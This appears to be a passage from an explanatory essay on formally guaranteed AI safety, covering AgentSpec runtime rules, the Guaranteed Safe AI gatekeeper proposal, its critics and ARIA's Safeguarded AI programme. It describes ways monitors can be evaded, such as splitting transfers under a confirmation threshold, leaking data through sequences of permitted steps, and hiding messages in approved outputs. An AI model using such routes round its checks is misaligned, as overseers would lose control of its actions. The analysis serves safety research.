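Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The agent might pick a new colleague also called Bob. The AgentSpec rule against this has "transfer" as its trigger and "the recipient is not a family member" as its condition, and its response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

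The rule is easy to read because its condition leaves out the hard part, which is how a program decides whether the account belongs to a family member. A program can check whether an obstacle is at most ten metres away from a measurement alone, but checking whether a message contains sensitive information requires a judgement about meaning.

With hand-written rules, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in ten categories of household tasks. It also kept simulated cars within the law in every scenario tested, and the checks took only milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, 95.56% of the household actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. They also identified 87.26% of the risky code and prevented illegal driving in five of eight scenarios. Wang and colleagues suggest that users review such rules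 before using them, though a reviewer can spot a wrong rule more easily than a missing one.

| System | Who writes the rules | Who makes them formal | What decides whether the symbols are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chip | A designer, in English | A language model, checked by experts | The simulator, or stored data about the real room |
| RoboGuard | A designer, in general terms | A language model, unchecked while the robot runs | The robot's map |
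| AgentSpec | Users, or a language model | The same | A separate test for each condition |

### Places and meanings

Many of the ways a robot arm can cause harm depend on where it is, so an engineer can list the places it must not enter and how fast it may move near people. If the arm is bolted to a table and reaches 0.8 metres, it can't hit someone standing two metres away, whatever its controller does. Other harms don't depend on the arm's position, such as handing someone the wrong pills.

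A software agent also has some rules of this simple kind. "Never write outside this folder" is a condition on the name of a file, and a program can check it exactly. But the harm an agent does often depends on what a permitted message means. "Take two tablets" is good advice or a fatal mistake depending on the medicine and the patient, and a filter that reads only the message can't distinguish the two. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, adds that nobody knows in advance how the recipient of a chatbot's reply will use it. It might end up in a political speech or on social media, so a modeller can't know whose mind to model.

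Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each allowed. If an agent needs confirmation only for transfers above $100, it can make 50 transfers of $99 and send $4,950 without asking anyone. A rule that tracks past transfers, such as a limit on the daily total, fixes this, but the designer has to foresee the problem and make the rule count transfers by every agent with access to the account.

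Other series are harder to describe. An agent may have permission to read a customer list, write summaries and share files with a contractor. If it does all three in that order, customer data may leave the company. The exact rule against this concerns information flow, which a monitor can't enforce by observing a single run. A designer can enforce a stricter rule:

G(*read* → G ¬*share*)

A rule can forbid the agent from sharing any file outside the company once it has read the customer list. This prevents leaks through shared files, but it also stops the agent from sending harmless files, such as a lunch menu, to a contractor.

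### A guarantee for AI in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the design to AI systems of all kinds, including future ones more capable than people. The extended design has three components. A *world model* describes what would happen as a result of the AI's output, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. As with a shield, the AI itself can remain opaque, and the guarantee needs the same five premises.

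Nothing the AI produces may affect the world until the verifier has approved it. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, calls this component a gatekeeper. The AI must supply a proof with its solution, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof, which takes little compute. This answers one of Hatfield-Dodds's objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify.

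Another objection from the talk is harder to answer. If a company releases an AI that only answers questions, anyone can use it to control a robot by repeatedly asking for the next command. The gatekeeper cannot restrict copies that people run without it.

An approved output might also contain a hidden message. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many practical tasks have more than one good solution, and for these the paper suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can convey.

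Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that detects when the world model is wrong and a trustworthy backup that takes over, since switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe. A guarantee that depends on a model needs a monitor, such as ModelPlex's, to detect when the model fails. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be right only if the guarantee were unconditional. The greater difficulty is that a backup can stop a car but can't undo some outputs, such as advice that someone has already followed.

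Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Dickson makes the same point with the software of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but the proof didn't cover the physical landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still support a guarantee if it includes everything that can happen. The claim "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true without anyone predicting the exact temperature. On synthetic DNA, Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effect on people would require simulating whole human bodies for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that it is enough to check that no protein of the virus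 can get it into a human cell, because then it can't infect anyone.

This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a shield that assumes icy roads makes a car brake too early on dry ones. It covers only infection, and Dickson mentions that a sequence could do harm in other ways, for example if someone inserted it into a cell by gene editing. In Omohundro's simpler version, a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine rejects all others. Hatfield-Dodds rightly objects that this moves the problem, but the scientific judgement moves to people who can take their time over each sequence.

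Broad models of people work less well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. But everything readers might do with a chatbot's message includes harmful uses of almost any message, so the winning region would be nearly empty, as it would be for a tank that can lose all its water in a second.

They also argue that an uncertain model can still support a weaker guarantee if the probability that it is wrong at any step is at most some ε. The risk then adds up over the steps, as with Scarbro and colleagues' per-step limit, and someone has to justify the value of ε.

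Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the system it predicts. Dickson points to a multi-year project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a model needs complete data only if its predictions have to be exact. Incomplete data works for a power grid, where a few measurements can keep the range of possible states narrow, but nobody has shown how to do the same for the state of someone's mind.

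Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalise, because harm depends on very many facts about the world. Changing the rule to "never give advice that the AI believes to be harmful" would require people to read the AI's beliefs reliably, so the guarantee would again depend on the internals of an opaque system. A measurable proxy for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

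"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where the specification covers everything people might want in every context. RoboGuard's general rules would fall near level 2, where an opaque AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. The safety chip's checked formulas are closer to level 5, where people review the parts of the specification that an AI has written.

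Ammann's main reply is that designers don't have to define human values. They can specify which states a particular system must not enter, use other AI systems to search the specification for gaps, and publish it for anyone to criticise. Other approaches to AI safety also depend on assumptions about what people want, and often leave them implicit. These are good reasons to write specifications down, but they don't show that an adequate one exists for every task.

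Ammann accepts this limit and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well are better candidates. Hatfield-Dodds's most persuasive complaint is that advocates refer to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but to current and near-future AI in general when they argue that it is necessary.

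### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the proposal into practice since 2024, through a programme initially directed by Dalrymple. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

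That plan has changed considerably. ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI for the purpose because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this went to software tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

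ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though those from the first round continue. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists continuing theoretical work, including a University of Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents. Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it.

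ARIA attributes the change partly to high-risk AI becoming openly available, which the programme had expected might not happen. This is another case of the premise of authority, since a gatekeeper protects only against the systems it controls.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the other premises are easier to meet there. Engineers can describe a program's surroundings far more exactly than they can describe a human body, and rules such as "this program never writes outside its own memory" have precise meanings. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Success in cybersecurity would strengthen the case for gatekeepers in software, but it wouldn't show that anyone can specify what counts as harmful advice.

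As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to check. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and surprising cases. For the rule about hot liquids, such a tool might show the designer that the rule permits a plan in which the robot carries a hot iron over someone's legs.
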